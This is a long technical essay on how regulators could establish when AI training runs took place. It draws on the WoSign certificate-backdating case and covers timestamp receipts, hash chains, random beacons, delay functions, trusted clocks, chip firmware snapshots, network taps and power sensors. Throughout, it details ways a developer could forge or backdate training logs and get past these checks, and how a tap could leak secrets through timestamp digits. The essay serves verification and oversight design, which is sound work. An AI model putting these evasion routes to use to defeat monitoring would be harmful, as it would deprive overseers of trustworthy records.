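In 2016 investigators caught a certificate authority that had backdated certificates to get around a deadline. Certificate authorities are companies that sign certificates, the files a browser uses to check that it has reached the right website. The authority chooses each certificate's start date. Industry rules banned authorities from issuing certificates with SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date on or after that day. An authority could get around this by entering a date in December 2015, much as the developer in the June filing could type "14 March" in May.

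WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, backdated certificates in this way. According to Wilson's *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date*, the case began on 1 July 2016, when a researcher posted in a public forum run by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. An issuing service run by StartCom, an Israeli authority, would supply certificates signed by WoSign if the user changed one setting. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* reports that a researcher obtained two SHA-1 certificates this way in July 2016, both with a start date of 20 December 2015.

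Mozilla's investigators then searched public archives of certificates. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes 62 SHA-1 certificates from WoSign with a start date of Sunday, 20 December 2015. Nearly all of WoSign's other certificates of this type were dated within office hours on Chinese working days, with a visible dip at lunch, which suggested that staff issued them by hand. The start times of the 62 were spread over the full twenty-four hours. The investigators thought it unlikely that employees had worked through that Sunday, day and night, at an unprecedented level of activity.

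Six of the 62 provided firmer evidence because they contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google had invented. Chrome gave certain certificates a special display only if they included these timestamps. WoSign had to obtain the timestamps before signing, because they are part of the signed file. One certificate had a start date of 20 December and a log timestamp of 18 January, so WoSign cannot have signed it before 18 January. Across the six, the gap between start date and timestamp ranged from 10 to 28 days. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this kind, and the gap in the others never exceeded 51 hours.

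WoSign admitted wrongly issuing the six certificates, which it blamed on delays and a software bug, and the two that the researcher had obtained. It insisted that it had properly issued the rest in 2015. No log timestamps contradicted this, but for several of these certificates, WoSign had issued nearly identical ones for the same websites in 2016 with a newer hash function.

A certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company, made WoSign's account much harder to believe. Tyro's old SHA-1 certificate, from a different authority, expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a public log recorded a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro, signed by StartCom and dated 20 December 2015. StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade that day, and WoSign had bought StartCom seven weeks earlier without disclosing it. The certificate also combined StartCom's old and new formats in a way Mozilla had seen elsewhere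 only in a companion certificate for Tyro.

Markham (2016) reported in *WoSign*, on Mozilla's forum, that WoSign admitted on 7 October to issuing 64 backdated certificates, including those for Tyro. WoSign had issued some deliberately, through a route it created for that purpose, and bugs had triggered the same route by mistake. Its chief executive had approved the Tyro certificates, and the company said it would remove him.

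Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* treats the backdating as WoSign's most serious failure. Mozilla blocked the known backdated certificates and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. Google and Apple also withdrew trust, though backdating was only part of the reason. Google (2016) reports that its investigation began with a certificate WoSign had issued for one of GitHub's domains without GitHub's permission.

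Mozilla's sanction applied to newly issued WoSign certificates, which Mozilla proposed to identify by their start dates. WoSign had already backdated certificates and could evade the sanction by doing so again, so Mozilla had to rely on a threat to end all trust immediately if anyone found further backdating.

Public logs have since removed much of this difficulty. Chrome requires log support for every public certificate issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, announced that Firefox has in effect required two log timestamps since version 135. Google's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that Chrome used log timestamps to limit the effect on existing customers when it withdrew trust from Entrust. Google also withdrew trust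 from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock certificates whose earliest log timestamp fell after 31 July 2025. An authority can still choose a certificate's start date, but backdating it no longer gets a new certificate past the cut-off.

An AI regulator could adopt the same rule and date every log by its first outside receipt, ignoring the date the developer typed. An honest developer that forgot to send its root would be unable to claim the true date. This seems fair if the regulator explains the rule in advance, since sending a root takes almost no effort.

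A receipt from 18 January shows that a log existed by then, but the log could be much older. The six WoSign certificates had the outside timestamp inside the signed file, so they must have been signed after that timestamp was issued. A verifier can get the same kind of evidence for a training log if the log includes a value from a random beacon, which nobody can know in advance.

### What a developer can still do with a valid receipt

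A developer can obtain a valid receipt for a false log. Reilly accepts that no register will detect a determined liar, though it can show when the lie was recorded and who signed it. This is somewhat useful because a developer that commits to its logs every day has to invent any false figures before it knows what other evidence the verifier will collect. The verifier still needs that evidence, such as re-execution of training segments or hashes made by network taps, to test the figures.

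A developer can also prepare several logs. On 15 March, if it expects its run to continue, it could commit to one log that ends on 14 March and another that does not. In June it could reveal whichever suits it and never mention the other, and the receipt would be genuine either way. An RFC 3161 timestamp does not identify who requested it, and a blockchain user can send entries from any number of accounts, so the verifier cannot tell how many versions exist.

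The remedy is to allow only one numbered sequence of commitments for each run. The developer registers the run with the verifier at the start and receives an identifier. Each commitment then includes that identifier, the next number and the hash of the previous commitment, and the register rejects a second commitment with the same number. The regulator needs one place where duplicates would be visible, which is a strong reason to keep its own register even if it doubts its own security. A developer might still register a spare run under another identifier and commit to a different version of events, so the verifier should require an account of every registered run, including those the developer calls abandoned.

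A third problem is that the developer might leave out records, such as those for the week in which it used twice as many chips, or stop committing when the run approaches a threshold. If it must send a root at noon every day, including days when the chips are idle, a missing day is obvious. But the developer can still remove entries made since the last root before it sends the next one. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, a proposed system for recording the actions of AI agents, concedes that an operator can suppress entries before the next outside timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or a second party that signs along with the operator. Hourly roots would cut the time available for tampering from twenty-four hours to one and require very few extra resources.

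Regular commitments do not reveal a run that the developer never registered. Reilly would require a periodic signed statement of what the register covers, how the operator looked for missing systems and any known gaps. The statement cannot reveal an omission by itself, but it gives the verifier a specific claim to check against spending records or network traffic. A developer that declares "all training on our 12,000 chips" would also find it much harder to explain an omission as a misunderstanding.

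Finally, a hash can reveal the contents of a short entry. If an entry contains only the number of chips in use, and the developer owns 12,000, anyone who sees the hash can try every number from 0 to 12,000 on a laptop in a fraction of a second and find the one that matches. The verifier will routinely see such hashes because the first hash in a path belongs to the neighbouring entry, so a developer that agrees to reveal entry 3 may disclose entry 4 by accident.

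Random padding, usually called a salt, prevents this. Reilly computes each hash as

c = H( name ‖ 0 ‖ salt ‖ 0 ‖ value )

where the name identifies the field, the zeros are separators, and the salt is a fresh random number of at least 128 bits. An outsider would have to guess among about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts as well as the value. For a million entries with one salt each, the salts take up about 17 megabytes.

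The salts create a new way to lose evidence. In Reilly's design, an operator that has to erase a value destroys its salt too and can then no longer open the commitment. Reilly calls it unsettled whether this satisfies privacy law. A developer under investigation could do the same to an inconvenient log entry and blame a disk failure. A regulator should require developers to keep the salts for the full retention period, and should treat any commitment they cannot open as a missing record. Training logs don't need to contain much personal data, so privacy law should seldom require developers to destroy them.

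Salts don't hide the timing of commitments. If a developer sends roots only while training, competitors who can see the register learn when its runs start and stop. Sending roots on a fixed schedule that includes idle days hides this and also makes omissions visible.

### Proposals for AI records

The techniques are old and widely used, but proposals to apply them to AI records are recent and mostly untested. Reilly's text comes closest to what a regulator's register would need. Each numbered entry contains the hash of the previous one, and the operator must obtain an outside timestamp at least daily. Corrections are added as new entries, and the old ones remain. A verifier that could not check the outside timestamp must not describe the record as verified.

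The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission does not imply IETF endorsement. The first version is dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027 unless the author updates or replaces it. The draft covers AI systems in use, with fields such as their purpose and human oversight, but has no record type for a training run. A regulator could keep the structure but would have to define entries for a run's start, checkpoints and running total of compute.

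Xu and colleagues describe a training ledger that begins with a commitment to the training data and the model's initial weights. At chosen steps, it records the batch of data, the test results and a commitment to the new weights, and links these entries in a chain of hashes. An auditor can later check that nobody has altered the sequence. The ledger has two gaps that matter for dating. It commits to the identifiers of the training documents, so a developer could change a document without detection unless its identifier is a hash of the content. Xu and colleagues also leave outside timestamps to future work, so a developer could build the entire chain all at once rather than during training. They tested their wider pricing scheme on a very small model with twelve training examples in each of three subjects, which is weak evidence of how it would perform on a large run.

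Racioppi's *Mandato* would record what AI agents do, not how developers train them, but its method for keeping records complete is relevant to training. Every instruction from an agent to an outside tool passes through one program, which decides whether to allow it and writes the log entry, so no action can take place without passing the point where recording happens. The system would use RFC 3161 timestamps at first and qualified eIDAS timestamps later. It is still being built, and Racioppi has published a test plan but no results. In a training cluster, the software that assigns work to chips might play a similar role, although the developer normally controls that software.

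Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, try to show that a fixed record is also true. Their research system combines Merkle commitments to the training data with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. Checking the final proof takes less than 200 milliseconds, but producing it takes about 17 to 31 seconds per training step, even though the method adjusts only a small set of added weights. Pre-training a large model involves far more computation. A proof of this kind would still need an outside timestamp, because a developer can prove a computation correct months after performing it.

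## Showing that a record was made no earlier than a given date

A receipt shows that a log existed by a given date but not how long before then it was written, so a developer can still file a log that it wrote in advance or copied from last year's run. Frequent receipts do not prevent this. In December the developer could split the finished log of a 60-day run into 1,440 pieces and set a script to send the verifier the hash of one piece every hour from 1 January. The developer would then have a genuine receipt for every hour of the 60 days.

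A long random number published in January rules this out if the record depends on it, because nobody can guess the number in December.

### Where the random values come from

A random beacon publishes random numbers on a fixed schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a prototype since 2013 that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with a sequence number, a time, a signature and the hash of the previous value. A verifier can therefore look up years later which value appeared at 14:00 on 9 January. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), NIST's draft standard for these services, adds shortcuts to the chain of hashes, so that fewer than 200 entries are enough to link two values published fifty years apart.

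Users have to trust that a beacon's operator did not compute its values early. A dishonest operator could generate the next year's values in December and pass them to a developer. Kelsey and colleagues propose that the operator insert unpredictable outside values at scheduled times, because it cannot compute later beacon values until it knows the inserted one. Training logs have the same dating problem and much the same remedy. The beacon standard was still a draft when NIST last updated its project page, *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, in February 2025.

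The drand beacon spreads trust across a consortium of organisations that run it jointly, according to Cloudflare's *League of Entropy*. The members produce each value together as a signature, and Cloudflare's *randomness generation* explains that a group smaller than a set threshold can neither predict nor influence it. A colluding group that reaches the threshold could compute future values. drand (2023) reports that its quicknet service, launched that August, publishes a value every three seconds, far more often than a training log needs.

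The verifier can also generate a random number and send it privately to the developer. This requires no beacon and may be the simplest option for a domestic regulator. It is harder to use as evidence before a court or a foreign government, because the regulator must show when it sent the number and that no official leaked it beforehand.

Rival states can each run a beacon and combine the values. In the format that Kelsey and colleagues describe, every beacon commits in one release to the random number it will reveal in the next. No operator can then choose its number after seeing the others, and the combined value is sound if even one operator is honest. An operator that dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the states need to agree in advance how to handle a refusal.

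### The value has to change the computation

A developer can add a genuine random value to old training figures. If it copies the beacon value for 14:00 on 9 January into the December log and hashes the result, the verifier learns only that someone assembled the file after that time. The training figures in it may be a year old. Such evidence was enough in the WoSign case, where the dispute was about when the company had signed a file, but it can't settle a dispute about when training took place.

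To date the training, the value must alter the training. Software needs random numbers at several points in a run, and it generates them from a seed, a short number that the developer normally picks. A verifier can instead require

seed = H( beacon value ‖ run identifier ‖ purpose )

where the purpose is a label such as "initial weights" or "data order". The verifier can recompute the seed and everything the software derives from it. The developer must register the run identifier before the beacon value appears, or it could try thousands of identifiers until one gave a convenient seed.

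The seed can set the model's initial weights, which are billions of random numbers. The verifier regenerates them and compares their hash with that of the first checkpoint. A run from last year started from different numbers, so its first checkpoint will not match. But this check dates only the start of the run. A forger could generate fresh initial weights, train for an hour, and then splice in last year's checkpoints. Only the segment containing the join would fail when rerun. Baker and colleagues call this a "glue-ing" attack and warn that random sampling would probably miss the join. They prefer to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as a search for abrupt jumps in the weights. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so it has no random initial weights to check.

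The order of the training data is more useful because it affects every step. If the seed determines that order, last year's checkpoints came from a different order, and a verifier who reruns almost any segment with the correct one will see the mismatch. Akgül and colleagues include a mode in which the software derives each batch from a shared seed and the step number, so a verifier can recompute each batch. Their seed does not have to be fresh, so it lets a verifier check the order of the data but not the date.

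The developer must commit to the dataset before it learns the value. Otherwise it could rearrange the files so that the new "random" order reproduces the old run's sequence of examples, and the old checkpoints would pass.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) applies the same idea to the first step of training. The developer commits to its data, initial weights and procedure. The verifier then picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer must run one full training step on them and prove that it did so correctly. The developer cannot have computed this step earlier because it did not know which examples would be picked. However, it chose the initial weights before the challenge, and they might come from a model it had already trained. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of where the weights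 came from to a later upgrade, which needs exact public rules for generating and rounding the numbers. The system has not been built yet, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

None of this helps much with the planning papers that determine when the EU's two-week deadline begins. A budget estimate doesn't involve a long computation that a random value could alter. A beacon value in the document shows that the developer finished that version after the value was published, but the developer may have had the same estimate weeks earlier.

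### Time and order constraints

Baker and colleagues include these ideas in a longer list of conditions that a genuine record should satisfy and that should be hard for a forger to meet. Under "time or order constraints", the verifier checks that the developer produced certain values in particular intervals or in a set order. They suggest several ways to modify a computation to make this check possible.

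One method is to make outputs depend on a value from the verifier, by changing the sampling seed or slightly perturbing the numbers that pass between the model's layers. The developer then can't have produced the outputs before receiving the value. Another is to have the developer share intermediate results more often, which shows that they existed by the time it shared them. A third is to make each output depend more strongly on the ones before it. Training steps already depend on each other, because each starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A developer could compute a finished model's answers in any order, but if the seed for each answer included the hash of the previous answer, it would have to produce them one after another.

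Baker and colleagues expect these constraints to make it harder to alter values later. They present them as untested suggestions and say it is unclear which set would be enough to rule out forgeries. Random initial weights and data order have somewhat better support, from limited experiments by Choi and colleagues on proving what data a model learned from.

### A 60-day run with hourly values

A random value and a receipt together place a computation between two dates. The 60-day run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, uses about 14,500 chips to train a model on 25 trillion tokens. At the start of every hour, the developer takes a new beacon value, which determines the order of the data for the next hour. Ten minutes later, the developer commits to the weights it has reached and to the log since its last commitment. Over 60 days, this produces 60 × 24 = 1,440 ten-minute windows.

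In the window that opens at 14:00, the developer learns which 2.9 billion tokens come next, trains on them using about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and sends the hash by 14:10. A forger can't send last year's log, because its checkpoints reflect a different order of data and would fail a check. It also can't prepare a log for every possible order, since a 512-bit value has 2^512 possibilities. Unless it finds a shortcut that imitates training with less compute, it has to do the full 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP within those ten minutes, which would occupy all 14,500 chips at the assumed speed and mean that it had done the declared work at the declared time.

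The forger can also invent figures, copy the beacon's random value next to them and submit the hash, all in less than a second, and the receipt will be genuine. The verifier discovers this only when it reruns the segment and gets different weights. Random values are therefore of little use unless the verifier later checks the computation, and the forger may go undetected if the verifier checks too few windows.

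Regulators can date the work from the remaining fifty minutes of each hour less precisely. The developer knows the data order for the whole hour at 14:00 and commits to the rest of the hour's work at 15:10, so that work could have taken place at any time in those seventy minutes. A developer with spare chips might finish it early and use the rest of the hour for something else.

This freedom grows quickly if the values are less frequent. With a single value on the first day, the developer immediately knows the entire data order, even if it still commits every hour. If it secretly has four times as many chips, it can finish the run in 15 days and store the results. A script then sends the 1,440 hashes of this real training on schedule and again gets genuine receipts, while the chips spend the remaining 45 days on an undeclared run.

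| New random values | Number in 60 days | Training that depends on each value | How far the developer can work ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 1 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Almost 60 days |
| Daily | 60 | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Less than a day |
| Hourly | 1,440 | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP | Less than an hour |

Daily values would be enough to defeat the December log and last year's run, and enough for most legal deadlines, which run in days. Hourly values are worth the extra work if the verifier wants to compare the log with electricity use or network traffic hour by hour. Neither schedule reveals extra chips. A developer with 29,000 chips could do the declared work on half of them, meet all 1,440 deadlines, and train a second model on the rest.

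A verifier that also wants to use the beacon to select segments for checking needs a separate, later value. The value that orders the data has to be public before the work starts, so if it also selected the checks, the developer would know during training which steps it could safely fake. The selecting value must therefore stay unknown until the developer has committed to the results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the two values separate for this reason. In a variant for limited storage, they divide the run into windows and fix the beacon rule before each one starts. No one may use the beacon value to choose what the developer must open until a signed or timestamped certificate has frozen the record at the end of the window. In the example, the verifier could take the selecting value at 14:11.

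### Verifiable delay functions

Some data centres may have no reliable connection to a beacon or a verifier every hour. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiable delay functions might help with timing, and cite a 2018 paper by Boneh and colleagues. Such a function takes a long time to compute, even for someone with thousands of machines, but the result is quick to check. A common version uses repeated squaring:

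1. The parties agree on a very large number N, the product of two primes that nobody knows, and on a number of steps T.
2. The developer turns its input, such as the hash of its latest checkpoint, into a number x.
3. It squares x, divides by N and keeps the remainder, then squares that remainder, and so on T times. The result is y = x^(2^T) mod N.
4. It also computes a short proof that y is correct.
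5. The verifier checks x, y and the proof in a fraction of a second.

With toy values of N = 77, x = 2 and T = 4, the sequence is 2, 4, 16, 25, 9. Each squaring uses the previous result, so extra machines do not speed up the sequence. Someone who knows the prime factors of N can take a shortcut, so N has to be chosen as carefully as the beacon. If we assume the fastest available machine can do a million squarings a second, T = 3.6 billion gives a delay of at least an hour.

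Suppose the developer takes one beacon value at the start of the run. Each hour it puts the hash of its latest checkpoint through the function, and the output sets the data order for the next hour. The developer cannot learn the next order until the delay has passed, so it cannot complete the 60-day log in much less than 60 days, even with four times the chips. A forger who starts from the January value in late February will not finish by early March. The verifier gets some of the benefit of hourly beacon values with only one message at the start and one receipt at the end.

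The function establishes only a minimum elapsed time. It does not show a calendar date, because the developer can pause between squarings for as long as it likes. It runs on a single processor, so it cannot show what the other 14,499 chips were doing. A forger can also feed it the hash of an invented checkpoint, which only a later check of the training would expose. The delay also depends on the forger's hardware. If the developer secretly has a machine that squares twice as fast, it can finish an hour's computation in thirty minutes. Baker and colleagues mention the idea in one tentative sentence, and using it inside a large training run remains a proposal.

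### Where random values are hard to use

Some developers train on data in a deliberate order, called a curriculum, such as moving from easy to difficult material or saving the best data for the end. Baker and colleagues accept that this limits how far the order can be randomized. Developers could still shuffle the data within each stage. If a stage contains a trillion tokens of similar quality, the developer loses little by using the beacon to set their order. A short final stage with a strict sequence leaves less random ordering for the verifier to check, so the verifier might instead rely on the small perturbations to the model's internal numbers. No one appears to have tested whether these perturbations would affect the quality of a large model.

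Reinforcement learning is harder to handle because the model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, so there is no finished dataset to shuffle. The random value can instead set the sampling seed. A model produces text by repeatedly drawing the next token from a set of probabilities, so a different seed leads to different attempts and then to different weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to the seed for each attempt, which allows a verifier with the same model to regenerate the text exactly. If the developer picks the seeds, they show only that the attempts are reproducible. To date the attempts, the seeds would have to come from a beacon or the verifier.

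Their basic design does not cover reinforcement learning, which they list among thirteen open problems. They recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score each answer, so the verifier does not have to check a separate scoring model. Baker and colleagues would also check that the developer has not generated its data in a way that makes forgery easier. Neither proposal has been tested at scale.

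Frequent reseeding may also interfere with engineering. Training software often loads data well before it needs it, so a value that arrives at 14:00 may not reach the chips until the preloaded batches run out. The rules could let each value take effect at a stated later step, though this would widen the window. When engineers return to an earlier checkpoint after a fault, it seems best to require that they use the current beacon value and keep the abandoned stretch in the log, since reusing the old value would let them try out an hour of training before recording it.

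Storing the copies adds some cost. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 1,440 hourly copies would take up nearly 1,200 terabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training. The developer could keep fewer copies and recompute the rest if it can repeat its training exactly.

The most common problem will probably be a missed window. A power cut, a broken network link or a failed beacon can stop an honest developer from committing by 14:10. Even if each window succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, a run with 1,440 of them has about a 24 per cent chance of missing none. For their audits, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count late or missing answers as non-compliance and do not let the verifier substitute an easier question. This is sensible once the developer knows what the verifier wants to see,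 because the developer could then fake an outage to hide a forgery. But if the same rule were applied to every hourly commitment, most honest runs would fail.

Work can still be dated when a commitment is missed. If nothing arrives at 14:10 but the next commitment arrives at 15:10, the work that used the 14:00 value can be dated to the seventy minutes between 14:00 and 15:10. If the beacon fails, the parties need a substitute named beforehand, such as a second beacon or a number from the verifier. If the developer could choose the substitute after the failure, it could pick a value it had already used in training.

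## Measuring at the data centre with equipment the developer does not control

Receipts and random values date a computation only if somebody later checks that it took place, and so far the developer has supplied all the evidence for that check. A verifier can collect independent evidence by taking its own readings at the data centre while the chips are running. To date those readings, it needs a clock that the developer cannot change.

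### Whose clock?

A server takes the time from its operating system, which the developer's administrators control. Most servers correct their clocks over a network with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The server notes when it sends a request (T1) and when the answer arrives (T4). An outside machine with a reference clock, the time authority, reports when it received the request (T2) and when it replied (T3). The server then estimates its own error as

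θ = (T2 − T1 + T3 − T4) / 2

The formula assumes that the request and the answer take equally long to travel. If someone delays only the answer by ten seconds, the server sets its clock five seconds slow. An administrator can change the date directly on an ordinary server, so this trick matters only when the verifier has tried to prevent direct changes to the clock.

A verifier could run its logging program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the operating system can neither read nor change. Intel calls its version an enclave. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) points out that this protection does not cover the operating system's timestamps, and *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) explains how a dishonest owner can exploit this. In the first generation of Intel's technology, an enclave had to rely on ordinary software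 to read the processor's time counter, and that software could return any number. In the newer generation, the enclave can read the counter itself, but the operating system can pause the enclave at any moment and someone can alter the counter during the pause. Intel's trusted-time function for enclaves has been deprecated since 2020.

A separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, can supply the time instead, but its owner can set it to run up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow. Over a seventy-day run, a clock that slow would count only about 47 days, so the last log entries would be dated about 23 days too early, an error longer than the EU's two-week notice period.

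Fernandez and colleagues designed Triad so that enclaves on several machines would keep time together and consult an outside time authority when none of the others could answer. Their software was not public, so Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, wrote their own version and attacked it. After a pause, an enclave adopts another machine's time if that time is later than its own, so the whole group follows the fastest clock. One compromised machine could therefore push the honest ones arbitrarily far into the future. An attacker could also slow a machine's own clock by delaying selected messages during calibration. A developer would need a slow clock to backdate a log, and would prefer a fast one to make its knowledge look recent.

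*TriHaRd* repairs this scheme. The enclaves still compare clocks, but they no longer set their own by another machine's, and an enclave that fails the comparison can't issue timestamps. In tests it withstood the known attacks. It assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. That assumption is poorly suited to a data centre where one developer runs all of them, so the verifier would have to place most of the group somewhere else.

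Newer processor features, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine and guard its time counter even against the software that manages the machine. But the verifier must then trust much more code, which is harder to audit. The protected counter measures only elapsed time, so the calendar date still has to come from an outside source. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, criticises the trusted timing services it covers for not including secure synchronisation.

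The simplest option for a regulator is to avoid relying on any clock in the data centre. The equipment sends out a hash, and the verifier records the arrival time on its own clock. The timing doesn't need to be very precise, because legal deadlines are measured in days. Even the clocks tested by Bettinger and colleagues typically drifted by only about ten seconds a day when nobody attacked them.

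### Snapshots of the model's weights

Shavit proposes that the training chips record traces of their own work through their firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. The process has four steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It copies the weights in the chip's memory to the host computer, which saves them in the developer's storage. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only one part, or shard.
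3. It computes the hash of that shard.
4. It either stores the hash in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash, the chip stays frozen until the server acknowledges it.

The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand.

The verifier's server assigns the time when the firmware sends out the hash. The developer cannot hold the message back for long, because the chip does no work until the acknowledgement arrives. At the average rate Shavit uses in his calculations, one snapshot per chip every ten days, the run on 10,000 chips would produce about 1,000 snapshots a day, or one every minute and a half. If the developer claimed in June that training had ended on 14 March, it would have to explain why hashes kept arriving in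 April and May.

For data centres with no outside connection, Shavit suggests storing the hashes on the chip. The date is then much less precise, because an inspector who finds a new hash knows only that the firmware recorded it since the last visit, and only if somebody noted the memory's contents at that visit. How often inspectors should visit and how many chips they should examine depends on the audit plan.

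A snapshot shows that certain numbers were in a chip's memory, but not that the chip computed them. A developer could load last year's checkpoints into idle chips one after another and get new hashes of old training. The verifier therefore needs the shard that was hashed and the record of the training that produced it, and still has to rerun part of the training, with the data in an order set by a recent random value.

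The freezes also slow the run if the other chips have to wait. Assuming each freeze lasts one second, a thousand a day would take up 1.2 per cent of the run's time. An outage at the verifier's server would be worse, because each chip would stop at its next snapshot and soon hold up the whole cluster.

Shavit describes a high-level design with several unsolved problems. The chip must reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, and must prevent the developer from reinstalling an older version that lacks logging. Nvidia set a partial precedent when it used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. The firmware must also find the weights, which different programs store in different places. It cannot easily distinguish training from work such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023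 lack the necessary features.

### Hashes of network traffic

A network tap does not depend on the training chips' firmware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device that would sit on the link between a data centre's chips and the outside world. Its taps would hash everything that enters or leaves.

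An outgoing packet first passes through a component that overwrites the parts of its header where the developer could hide a message. This component also evens out the timing of packets, which could carry a signal too. The device then hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. The developer stores the traffic so that it can later produce the data behind any hash the verifier selects.

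The developer has to be sure that a device serving the verifier does not leak the developer's secrets. A passive splitter, essentially fused glass that divides the light in a fibre, gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that nothing else has left. Both parties receive each hash at almost the same moment and record the time, so neither has to accept the other's clock.

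Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why the tap should not send its own timestamps. A precise timestamp has more digits than anyone can check, and a malicious tap could use the uncheckable digits to leak secrets. If the tap sent 1,000 hashes a second, each with the time to the nanosecond, and the developer couldn't verify the last three digits, those digits could carry about 10 bits per timestamp, or 108 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about twenty years, but stealing valuable source code would take only minutes or hours.

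A tap with no timestamps could still pass hidden messages by sending its hashes slightly early or late. In Cankaya's design, the hashes therefore pass through a gateway that the developer controls. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself, and it can send the hashes in batches or after random delays. A second splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the gateway has not altered the hashes.

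Batching the hashes protects secrets but makes the dates less precise. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a 10-millisecond buffer for ordinary traffic, and delaying the hashes by that much would not affect a legal deadline. But if the gateway released hashes once a day, the verifier could tell only the day on which the traffic had passed. Because the developer runs the gateway, the parties also need to agree on a maximum delay. Without one, a hash that arrives on 15 March shows only that the traffic passed at some time before then. Cankaya suggests that the tap could sign the root of a growing hash tree, which would reveal whether the developer had dropped any hashes on the way.

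How much traffic each hash covers also matters. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens a second, with one token per packet. One hash per packet would add up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and each token would be easy to guess from its hash, as a short log entry is. They suggest that grouping 100 packets per hash would solve the guessing problem. One hash a month would need almost no storage, but the verifier would wait a month for its first receipt and would have to reproduce the whole month's traffic to check it.

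These taps are less useful for dating training than for dating the use of a finished model. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the cluster, where a tap at the boundary cannot record it. Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for traffic to and from customers, and say that it prevents a developer from getting the results of hidden work out but does not prevent the work itself. To monitor training more directly, Cankaya would put taps on the internal network, which carries so much data that they would probably have to copy only random samples of the light.

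A boundary tap can still help if the developer uses hourly random values. Each value enters the data centre through the tap, and the commitment to the resulting weights leaves through it. The finished model must also leave at some point for anyone outside to use it. The verifier would then have dated hashes for the start and end of each training window, but not for the computation in between.

Nobody has built the complete device, but many of its parts are already in use. Cankaya and colleagues say their proposal is conceptual and still needs empirical validation. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to tap, timestamp and record traffic on its Frankfurt network. Its taps can write the timestamps themselves because the exchange owns both the taps and the network. Nobody has tested the arrangement for two parties that distrust each other.

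### Power and other physical sensors

Training a model on thousands of chips uses a lot of electricity, and a meter can record this without reading any data. Baker and colleagues propose measuring power, temperature and electromagnetic signals with analogue sensors separate from the AI chips. The verifier would compare the sensors' readings with the declared work. Undeclared computation might make the declared work seem unnecessarily slow, raise the chips' power draw above what that work needs, or produce detailed patterns in the readings that do not fit it.

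In the simplest arrangement, a sensor on the power supply would send its readings to a recorder, and the verifier would date them on arrival, as it would the hashes from a tap. The sensor should round its readings, because the extra digits could also carry secrets. A domestic regulator may also be able to get dated readings from the electricity supplier, which has its own meter and is not involved in the training.

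If each of the 10,000 chips in the June filing accounts for one kilowatt, including cooling, the cluster would draw about 10 megawatts during training. If the log shows a start on 4 January but the meter shows 2 megawatts until mid-March, the log is wrong.

Interruptions in a run allow a finer test, because power use should fall each time the cluster stops, and the log should show an interruption at the same minute. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 chips had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the seventy-day run would have about 340. If the developer had taken last year's log and changed its dates, hardly any of the interruptions would line up with the drops in power. The developer could still invent a log in May that fits its own power readings, unless it had been committing to its log every day.

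Power readings do not identify the model, or even show that the chips were training one. A developer could fill idle time with pointless arithmetic. It could also plug in heaters, which would use about 16.8 million kilowatt-hours over seventy days, or €1.7 million of electricity at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Sensors on individual racks would make the heaters easier to detect, but not the pointless arithmetic.

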